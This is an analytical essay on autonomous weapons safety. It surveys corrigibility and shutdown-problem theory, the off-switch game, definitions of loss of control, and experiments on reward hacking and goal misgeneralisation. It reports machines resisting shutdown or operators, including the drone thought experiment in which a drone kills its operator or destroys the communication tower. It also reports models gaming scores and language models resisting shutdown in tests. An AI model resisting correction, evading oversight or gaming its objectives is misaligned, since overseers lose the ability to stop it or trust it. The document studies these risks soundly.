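Khlaaf and Myers West take nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. For nuclear plants he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered similar to ordinary risks that people already accept. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risks and let society decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public process has set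 comparable limits for AI. They say that companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap, and have used talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks to justify fielding systems that established methods would reject.

They call the result "safety revisionism", because it keeps the old words but changes their meaning. Traditionally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. AI companies have applied the term to much vaguer claims, for instance that a model will not try to undermine its makers' safety measures, without specifying a numerical limit or a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object to general benchmarks for the same reason. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly,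 a model's score on puzzles is weak evidence of how well it would choose targets. The drone example supports them on this point, since no one could judge its safety from its rates of 98% and 1% without also knowing the amount of traffic.

They also reproduce the scale that engineers use for safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a plant. It grades a function by how often it fails when needed:

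| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 1 | 1% to 10% |

If holding fire is treated as a safety function that is needed each time a civilian vehicle passes, the drone's 1% false-alarm rate falls on the border between the two lowest levels. The comparison is rough, because engineers normally choose the level after studying the hazard, but the brochure's seemingly demanding specification would look lax in a chemical plant.

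Khlaaf and Myers West argue more persuasively that safety thresholds are missing than that they are falling. They show that public limits are lacking and that familiar terms have changed their meaning, but they don't identify a weapon that passed a test it would have failed under older rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons became stricter on paper in 2023, when it added a reference to the traditional system safety standard. Their argument applies better to the AI that helps officers find and choose targets, which may not count as part of a weapon. A company that tests whether a model would deceive its makers is looking for a danger that older methods might miss. Such testing weakens safety only if someone offers the results as proof that a targeting system is safe.

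They also refuse to judge machines against average human performance, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This rules out a common argument for autonomous weapons, that a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than the soldiers it replaces. This seems to go too far. If the alternative to the drone is an artillery barrage, the number of bystanders each would kill is surely relevant, though it shouldn't be the only test.

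In an earlier statement, the AI Now Institute complained that parties with an interest in selling or using military AI were setting arbitrary thresholds without independent scrutiny, and that corporate and military secrecy made this worse. It saw strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence showed that the systems were safe enough. An army that believes its enemy will keep using military AI is unlikely to agree to a moratorium, but the complaint about who sets the thresholds would apply even to very accurate systems.

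Whoever sets the threshold for unintended strikes also decides whether a weapon counts as defective in the narrow sense. If the army's specification allows at most 5% of strikes to be unintended, the drone on the road with 10 targets has a bug. If an official raises the limit to 60%, it no longer counts as having one, but the drones will still hit about ten unintended vehicles.

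## Theories of why a machine might resist its operators

The drone on the ordinary road hit the wrong vehicles because its classifier made mistakes that its specification allowed. A machine may resist its operators without making such mistakes. In the opposed abort, the drone's planner delayed obeying the order because obeying would have scored zero. The planner maximised its score well, but the score left out something its users cared about. This is the hardest case for the reduction claim because the weapon may be working very well towards the wrong goal.

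Resistance also interferes with the usual way of fixing bugs. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Corrigibility* that engineers who find a bug in an ordinary AI system can stop the system and change it however they like. If a system resists, its engineers may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to stop the system.

### The instrumental argument

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable machine would tend to protect itself even if nobody had designed it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. A machine that maximises the number of tanks destroyed can expect to destroy fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to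 prevent the change, even if it can tell that its programmers never meant it to have its present goal.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned part of this argument into a theorem in 2024. His machine can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Under six assumptions, the machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The most debatable assumption is that the machine's preferences depend only on what follows from interfering with the button, not on the interference itself.

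Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a machine may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Staying switched on might help with one goal and conflict with another, so anyone making the argument needs to specify which goals the machine has and how it weighs them. Thorstad compares the machine to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but also wants to obey, and drops it when told to. People also seldom ask a machine to stop without a reason, so a machine that takes the request seriously should become less confident that carrying on is a good idea.

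Thorstad mainly discusses machines that might cause human extinction, and some of his objections are weaker for weapons. He argues that extinction would badly hinder many goals, which gives a machine pursuing them a reason to accept shutdown. But killing a busload of passengers doesn't hinder the goal of destroying tanks. His point about multiple goals also depends on which goals the makers include. A planner that counts only destroyed vehicles gives no weight to anyone's wishes, so it is more like the machine in the instrumental argument than like the dog.

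### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help with them. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should repair its safety measures or report that they have broken. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems. Part of the appeal is that programmers wouldn't have to write down everything people value, as long as they could fix their mistakes.

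Soares and colleagues would rather build a machine that has no reason to resist its operators than keep the machine's goal and add penalties for resisting. They argue that a machine with such penalties would still have a reason to look for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

They tried to do this for a machine with a shutdown button, and wanted its goal to satisfy five conditions:

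- It gives the machine a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It gives the machine no reason to prevent a press.
- It gives the machine no reason to cause a press.
- It gives the machine a reason to make sure that any systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, the machine pursues its normal goal.

The simplest design gives the machine its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the reward. Suppose that a mission is worth 10, that there is a 50% chance of a press, and that the machine can change this chance to 10% or 90% by taking a step that lowers the value of the mission to 9. Its expected scores are:

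| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If a machine is rewarded for being shut down, it does best by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button when the reward is too low, and by getting them to press it when the reward is too high. The second case could be dangerous in a weapon, because one way to get people to press the button is to do something alarming. Only a reward that matches the value of the mission gives the machine no reason to interfere.

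The value of a mission changes as events unfold, so a fixed reward for shutting down won't match it for long. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a technique called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the reward so that the machine always expects the same score whether or not its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found that their version of it fails in two ways. The machine won't give up any of its score to make sure that other systems it builds can be shut down, because the adjustment compensates it for any loss. It also acts as if the button could never be pressed, which can lead to strange plans. In their example, the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it calculates a value of 10, because heads is now the only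 result in which the button isn't pressed.

Later work has found conditions under which the technique does better. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can make a machine follow shutdown instructions, in a weak sense, if it will still be able to obey regardless of its earlier actions and if caution has no downside. Both conditions are hard for a weapon to meet. For example, a drone that waits for confirmation may lose its target. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer to counteract the incentive to resist, even in very advanced machines.

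Thornley would instead train machines to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because they would give up large benefits that take longer to achieve. That drawback might be easier to accept in a weapon than in an office assistant, since an army often wants a drone's attack to end on time. At a workshop in January 2026, Nayebi (2026) still defined corrigibility by the five conditions from 2015.

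### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach. They imagined a machine whose goal is to do what a human wants, but which isn't sure what that is. The machine moves first and has three options:

- Act: carry out the plan without giving the human a chance to stop it.
- Switch off: do nothing, which is worth zero.
- Defer: propose the plan and wait while the human either allows it or switches the machine off.

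The machine has the same goal as the human, so it can't do worse by deferring if the human always judges correctly. The human will allow a good plan and stop a bad one.

Suppose that a weapon's software gives a proposed strike a 0.99 probability of being worth +10 to its users, and a 0.01 probability of being worth −100 because the target is a bus. The expected values are:

- Acting: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.
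- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to a perfect operator: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9.
- Deferring to an operator who stops every bad strike but also wrongly stops 15% of good ones: 0.99 × 0.85 × 10 ≈ 8.4.

The weapon should defer to the perfect operator, because avoiding the bad strike adds 1 to the expected value. Deferring to the other operator also gains that 1 but loses about 1.5 because the operator stops some good strikes, so the weapon does better by acting alone. It should defer only if the operator wrongly stops fewer than about 10% of good strikes.

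That limit depends heavily on how likely the weapon's software thinks a bad strike is:

| Estimated chance of a bad strike | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect operator | Deferring pays if the operator wrongly stops fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 53% of good strikes |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1% |

Overconfidence therefore makes a machine harder to stop. If the true chance of a bad strike is 1% but the software estimates it at 0.1%, the weapon will override an operator who wrongly stops 5% of good strikes, even though deferring to that operator would be better. The value the makers assign to a bad strike matters just as much. If hitting a bus counted as −1,000 rather than −100, the same weapon would defer to any operator who stopped every bad strike and allowed some of the good ones.

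Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, they argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless.

The operator who stops 15% of good strikes is a problem for the reduction claim. The weapon has the goal its makers and users intended, estimates the odds correctly, and scores better on their own scale by ignoring the operator, so it resists without being misaligned. An engineer could still say it has a bug in the broad sense, because the operator intended the strike to stop. But the users also intended the weapon to produce the best results on that scale, and it can't do both. Most armies would surely want it to obey anyway. If so, they want obedience for its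 own sake, which the scale doesn't include.

### What the critics reply

The game makes several assumptions that may not hold in combat: the machine and the human want the same thing, the human's choice depends on how good the plan is, and they play only once. It also assumes that waiting for an answer does no harm, which is false for a weapon defending a ship against incoming missiles. Finally, it assumes that the machine can learn what the human wants only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine could learn this in other ways, it might have less reason to leave its off switch working. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the patterns in the original are typically unrealistic.

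Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, concentrates on misleading signals. He imagines a digital assistant that is 90% sure its user will like an expensive hotel. The expected value is 40 if it books without asking and 40.5 if it asks first. But if the user's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, perhaps because the assistant misheard or the user isn't being honest, the assistant does better by not asking. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers the problem of getting the machine's goal right, but Neth concludes that its initial beliefs about people matter a great deal and may be just as hard to get right.

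This objection is probably stronger for weapons than for hotel bookings. An enemy would benefit from forging an abort order, so a weapon that allows for deception has good grounds to treat an abort order as possibly fake. Authentication would help detect forgeries, but it wouldn't help when a decoy has fooled the real operator.

An operator can also judge badly simply because the machine knows things that the operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has found code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. Old code does little harm on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best possible average payoff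 is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational user therefore does better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less often.

A drone and its operator could easily each have information the other lacks. The drone's infrared camera may pick up details that the video feed doesn't show, while the operator may have heard that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago.

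Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a simpler problem, an error in the machine's software. In his example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs in the formula that scores the machine's actions. A machine with this error calculates that a potentially harmful action is good whatever the human really wants, and an order to stop does not change that result. Half the time the action does no harm, but the other half it does 50 units of harm, which makes the machine worse than useless on average.

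Carey found that hard-wiring the machine to obey the stop order solves the problem, as long as the machine can't avoid the situations in which the order works. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the software has many errors. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or ignore the module.

Resistance can come from a coding error, such as a misplaced sign, from a goal that the programmers implemented correctly but shouldn't have specified, or from a sensible goal combined with doubts about the operator. Resistance alone therefore doesn't show what kind of fault a system has. If "bug" means a coding error, the claim that resistance is just a bug is right only about the first case.

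### Is loss of control always a malfunction?

Some researchers do treat all of these as malfunctions. In the Loss of Control Playbook, a report for the research group Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) write that "absent a malfunction, it is implausible that LoC [loss of control] will materialize". They divide malfunction into misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for any other reason. For example, when asked about a certain rare string of characters, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues expect pure malfunctions to remain a danger even if researchers solve misalignment, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never have one.

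Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers on the subject never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control because they can't set or change their goals, because they fail to sense, decide or act properly, because they lack the capacity to cope with what happens, or because parts of their organisation pursue conflicting goals. For example, a driver with the sun in their eyes can lose control of a lorry that has nothing wrong with it. Some losses of control are predictable results of how people set a system up.

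Under this definition, a delivery company can be in control of its deliveries without controlling how each driver steers, and a commander whose drones reliably destroy only enemy tanks could be in control even if nobody can recall them. Because the dead can no longer set goals, Chin and colleagues also count killing combatants as a way for autonomous weapons to cause loss of control, which would include killings by a weapon that works perfectly.

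Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, build on a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, who distinguished safety from reliability. They treat a system as a controller that keeps a process within safe limits, and control is lost when the process goes outside them. An analyst looks for unsafe commands and their causes in the controller's reasoning, its picture of the process, its sensors and any delays. For example, an operator might order an attack on a road that looks empty because the video is ten seconds old. Barrett and colleagues write that such systems can be dangerous "even when every component is behaving exactly as intended", though their analysis does not cover misalignment.

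Much of this disagreement is about words. Stix and colleagues define malfunction by what people intended, which is close to the broad sense of "bug", while Barrett and colleagues mostly deny that a component has to break. Both could accept that the drone with the delayed video did something nobody wanted. The two groups also consider events of very different sizes. Stix and colleagues call an event a "deviation" unless its severity and persistence reach a threshold, set at about $1.4 billion in economic losses. A drone that hit one bus would normally fall far below that threshold, but Barrett and colleagues could analyse it as a loss of control.

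Researchers still have a substantive disagreement about whether making the AI work as intended would be enough to prevent loss of control. Suppose that an air-defence system identifies and attacks incoming missiles exactly as intended, but so quickly that its operator can't check any of its choices. An airliner then appears in circumstances nobody foresaw, and the system shoots it down. Chin and colleagues could blame a lack of capacity, since no operator can check that many targets in the time available. Barrett and colleagues could blame the lack of feedback. Stix and colleagues would have to find a malfunction in the AI or say that the whole arrangement of people and machines had malfunctioned. In the second case, "malfunction" would cover almost anything that went wrong, and their claim that loss of control requires a malfunction would be of little use to an engineer.

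Barrett and colleagues seem closer to the truth about this kind of case. The army could improve the software for years without giving the operator any more time. The Playbook's own recommendations partly reflect this, since they focus on where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Its distinction between misalignment and malfunction is also worth keeping, even if the two overlap, because a system that has only broken won't work against the people trying to repair it.

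### Weapons with narrow, fixed software

Little of the theory about machines resisting their operators applies to most of today's autonomous weapons. Soares and colleagues say that it is straightforward to make a simple machine shut down when someone presses a button, and that the problem arises only when a machine has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider ways of stopping that person. A Harpy drone homing in on a radar has no representation of its operator, its off switch or its own future. It may be impossible to recall, but that is because of how its makers built it.

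The drone that resists an abort order is somewhere in between. Its planner can resist without understanding people, but only if it treats the order as an event that lowers its score and has some choice about when to process it. Engineers can remove that choice by sending the order straight to the flight controls, much as Carey recommends. This is easier in a drone than in a very capable machine, because a drone's software has few options and engineers can list them.

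*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could become uncontrollable and are prone to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but not the real world. These are reasonable concerns about weapons that learned how to behave by trial and error, but they hardly apply to one that follows fixed rules and uses a trained classifier only to recognise targets. Such a weapon can still hit a bus if its classifier mistakes the bus for a target.

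### Weapons directed by general-purpose models

A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT is much closer to the machine in the instrumental argument. It can plan, its training text includes much discussion of off switches, and it can infer that an order to stop would end its task. If an army let such a model direct a group of drones, the weapon system would have the ability to plan, which most weapons lack.

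The model would also have learned from a vast range of examples to follow requests and respect people's wishes. Thorstad thinks the instrumental argument overlooks this kind of learning, which he expects to carry over to new situations. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either. This is a good reply to the claim that a model is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. It is less reassuring if an army retrains the model for combat, because the new training could weaken the habits his argument relies on.

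The condition about other systems, which utility indifference failed to meet, would matter in practice because a model that directs drones may write their instructions or hand tasks to other software. Switching off the model might not stop drones it had already launched, so each drone would need its own way to receive an abort order. Engineers would also have to decide what "off" means. Soares and colleagues ask whether a machine halfway through constructing a building should stop its heavy equipment at once, even if that endangers people nearby. Similarly, a drone carrying explosives over a town can't safely just cut its engine.

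An army could reduce the danger by limiting the model's access. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and they list the military among the settings that need the most care. They doubt that such limits will last, because people gain an advantage by loosening them. For instance, a model that may only propose targets is slower than one that may also attack them.

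A simple, separately tested abort receiver in every drone would probably do more than anything else to keep the model directing the drones from overriding its operators. But it works only if someone decides to send the abort order. If the operator learns about the battle mainly from the model's reports, that decision will depend on whether the reports are accurate and complete.

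## Experiments and simulations

The drone whose planner delays an abort order is an invented example. The US Air Force did not see something worse happen in a simulation, although many people briefly believed in June 2023 that it had. But researchers have trained game-playing programs that skilfully pursue the wrong goal, and the Air Force has tested targeting software that was wrong most of the time but reported high confidence.

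### The drone that turned on its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that attacked its own operator. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* reported it as a simulated test. In Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator approved or rejected each attack. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and after the operator rejected some attacks, it killed the operator. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's commands.

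The Guardian (2023) described this as "a virtual test staged by the US military". On 2 June the society added a correction to its report. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident happened and no details of who devised the thought experiment.

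Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". He was partly right. A thought experiment can show what a scoring rule rewards, because that is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that there are ten missile sites, that the operator would veto three of the attacks, and that the drone can kill the operator or destroy the tower at the start, at no cost to itself:

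| Scoring rule | Obey the operator | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per site destroyed | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus 5 for killing the operator | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| The same, minus 5 for either attack | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| One point per site destroyed with the operator's approval | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Hamilton's story follows the first two rows. The third rule works until the drone finds another way to avoid vetoes, such as flying behind a hill. Soares and colleagues saw this weakness in penalties. The last rule gives the drone no reason to silence its operator, but it does give it a reason to win approvals, perhaps by reporting a school as a missile site.

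A thought experiment cannot show whether training would produce these plans, or how often. A program that learns by trial and error can learn to attack its operator only if the simulation contains an operator to attack, and engineers have little reason to include one. The War Zone also asked how the drone could have fired at all if it needed human approval for each strike. The story makes sense only if the approval was a message the drone could disregard rather than a lock on its weapons.

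In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he didn't think the events could have happened as described. Paul Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, was also sceptical. He said programs trained this way often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controller. More often they take instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. Michael Horowitz, who had led the revision of the Pentagon's directive, said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed officials thinking ahead about safety. That seems generous, since Hamilton said the idea came from outside the military.

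The story concerns loss of operator control, specifically a drone resisting its operator. If the drone had been built, it would have had a bug in the narrow sense only if its specification made the operator's veto binding. Whether a real weapon could behave like this depends on how its makers enforce the veto. In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, aerospace engineer Steve Wright says that designers always add a second, conventionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" if the first does something strange. If that computer released a weapon only after a fresh approval, killing the operator or destroying the tower would not help the drone strike its targets.

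### The boat that went in circles

Experiments support Scharre's point about loopholes. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to earn a higher score. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

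DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets had changed which strategy was best. Designers often add such points to speed up learning, since an untrained agent may never reach the finish line. One way to avoid the problem is to award points for progress along the course and deduct them when the boat goes back, so that a full circle earns nothing.

If the specification was to maximise the game's score, the program had a bug only in the broad sense, though an obvious one. The result is closer to hitting unintended targets than to loss of operator control, because the researchers could stop the program at any time. Similarly, a drone trained in simulation to earn a point for every hit might keep attacking a tank that was already burning. Testers would probably notice that, as the researchers noticed the boat's behaviour, but a less visible loophole could go undetected until the weapon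 was in use.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right score

The boat's score was a poor measure of what its designers wanted, but a program can also learn the wrong goal from a good score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a game whose character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin.

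The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. If the character died or got stuck, the program was incompetent. If it reached the end without the coin, the failure was goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the program was still skilled but pursued the wrong goal. To find out what that goal was, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The character reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so the program had learned to go right, not to reach the wall. In another game, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which did not settle whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

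A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a program trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The small difference may only reflect the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that nobody had designed. A program earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed that bot past every obstacle, losing points along the way, and did far worse than a program moving at random. Its inputs included its own past score, so it had the information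 it needed to detect the mistake.

A program can also create unfamiliar conditions by succeeding at its task. Another program trained in runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so it learned to collect shields. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. A weapon that destroyed every enemy vehicle early in a long mission could likewise keep acting as if enemies were still present.

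More varied training helped in both studies. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. But engineers must know what to vary, and making a program more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a program that is better at predicting the results of its actions may pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

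Shah and colleagues distinguish the designers' wishes, the blueprint they use to build the system, and the system's behaviour. The boat-racing program followed a blueprint that departed from the designers' wishes, whereas the CoinRun program departed from its blueprint by ignoring the coin. If the blueprint is the specification, only the CoinRun program had a bug in the narrow sense. So misalignment can be a narrow bug, which supports the reduction claim in this case. But testers could not have found the bug on the training levels, where going right and getting the coin earned the same score, and there was no faulty line of code to correct. If the specification had required only a certain score on levels like those, the program would have had no narrow bug.

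None of these programs had an operator trying to stop it, so the experiments are mainly relevant to unintended targets. They apply best to weapons that learn how to act in simulated combat. Armed forces are interested in such systems. Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2020 contest in which an AI pilot beat a human pilot in five simulated dogfights. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so they provide little evidence of how common it is.

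### What later experiments added

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment and checked whether low scores came from incompetence by measuring how well programs achieved the unintended goal, for which they had never been rewarded. The programs did well at it, so they had kept their skills. The paper proposes concentrating training on situations in which a program falls furthest short of the best possible score, which gives more weight to rare but revealing situations.

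Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. The model learned to choose the position instead of the right answer, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it behave badly in general. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links this result to goal misgeneralisation. If an army retrains a general-purpose model for combat, side effects may therefore appear in tasks very different from the ones it tests.

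Poorly chosen scores also remain a problem. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want*, two OpenAI models in a 2026 test of hacking skill tried to get the stored answers instead of solving the problems. As in the boat race, the models could score well without doing the task, though they were far more capable than the boat-racing program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both a poorly chosen score and a wrong goal learned from it. Some language models have also resisted being shut down in laboratory tests. This bears directly on operator control, but the tests did not involve fielded weapons, and a model's obedience may depend on details of the test.

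### Target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Most of today's autonomous weapons are more likely to misidentify something than to pursue a wrong goal. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, disclosed a trial in which target recognition failed badly. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program was trained on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25% of the time but had 90% confidence in its answers.

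A commander who trusted that confidence would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications but get about 75. A common safeguard is for software to ask a person when its confidence is low, but that probably wouldn't have caught most of these mistakes. Overconfidence caused a similar problem in the off-switch game.

Simpson said that the result was "not the algorithm's fault", because the Air Force had given it the wrong training data. The program therefore probably had no bug in the narrow sense, unless its specification covered the second sensor. The trial is relevant to unintended targets, but Simpson's round figures don't separate missed missiles from other objects that the program mistook for missiles, and only the second kind of error would directly cause a wrong strike. The program was experimental, but the lesson applies easily to fielded weapons, which will often see their targets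 from new angles in combat. Armies also find it harder than car makers to collect varied pictures, because Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a less formal demonstration in October 2020. An executive of a military sensor company was praising an algorithm's ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones when its video marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for mistakes that appeared in testing, but they may learn of others only after the weapon has fired.

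The usual remedy for overconfidence is to train a classifier to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) criticises this approach because the sample often leaves out the images most likely to fool the classifier. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made a detector's confidence more accurate, but the detector still located objects less well than in clear weather. In another experiment, a detector trained on one collection of road images and tested on another failed mostly by missing objects. A drone that misses a tank doesn't fire at it, but a drone that also checks for civilians near its target becomes more dangerous if it misses them.

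High scores in familiar conditions are now common. Ramirez (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, reports 98% accuracy for a model trained to identify details of military vehicles in radar images. By contrast, *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested general-purpose models on scenes without training them for the task. On one set of images, the best result was about 65%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it reasoned step by step and chose from a fixed list. The figures aren't directly comparable because the images and tasks differ, and today's models are much stronger than those of 2024. Still, an army could tell little from the 98% figure alone about how the first model would perform in a new country.

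Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that if engineers keep adjusting a weapon after trials in temperate Europe, its performance in the tropics may decline, even if its training included tropical images. Finding such patterns in a classifier's mistakes is slow because people have to look through them by hand. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, used a model that handles both images and text to group the mistakes and describe what they had in common. It found flaws that the researchers had deliberately added to ordinary pictures. On military pictures, it grouped mistakes by the surroundings shown, but its descriptions of the groups overlapped.

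### Language models and the laws of war

A general-purpose model that helped choose targets would also have to apply the rules on what it may attack. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on those rules, using 519 questions based on the US law-of-war manual, rules of engagement and military ethics regulation, and found large differences between the models. It recorded refusals as well as wrong answers. Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on whose intentions matter, as in the dispute over Claude.

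Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee following it, so *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measures the two separately. It uses 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and experts in military law identified the legal limits in each. One score measures how many of these limits a model mentions, and another measures how often its recommended action respects them. A model that overlooks a hospital is incompetent, but one that mentions the hospital and recommends the strike anyway has a different problem, which more training in spotting hospitals won't solve.

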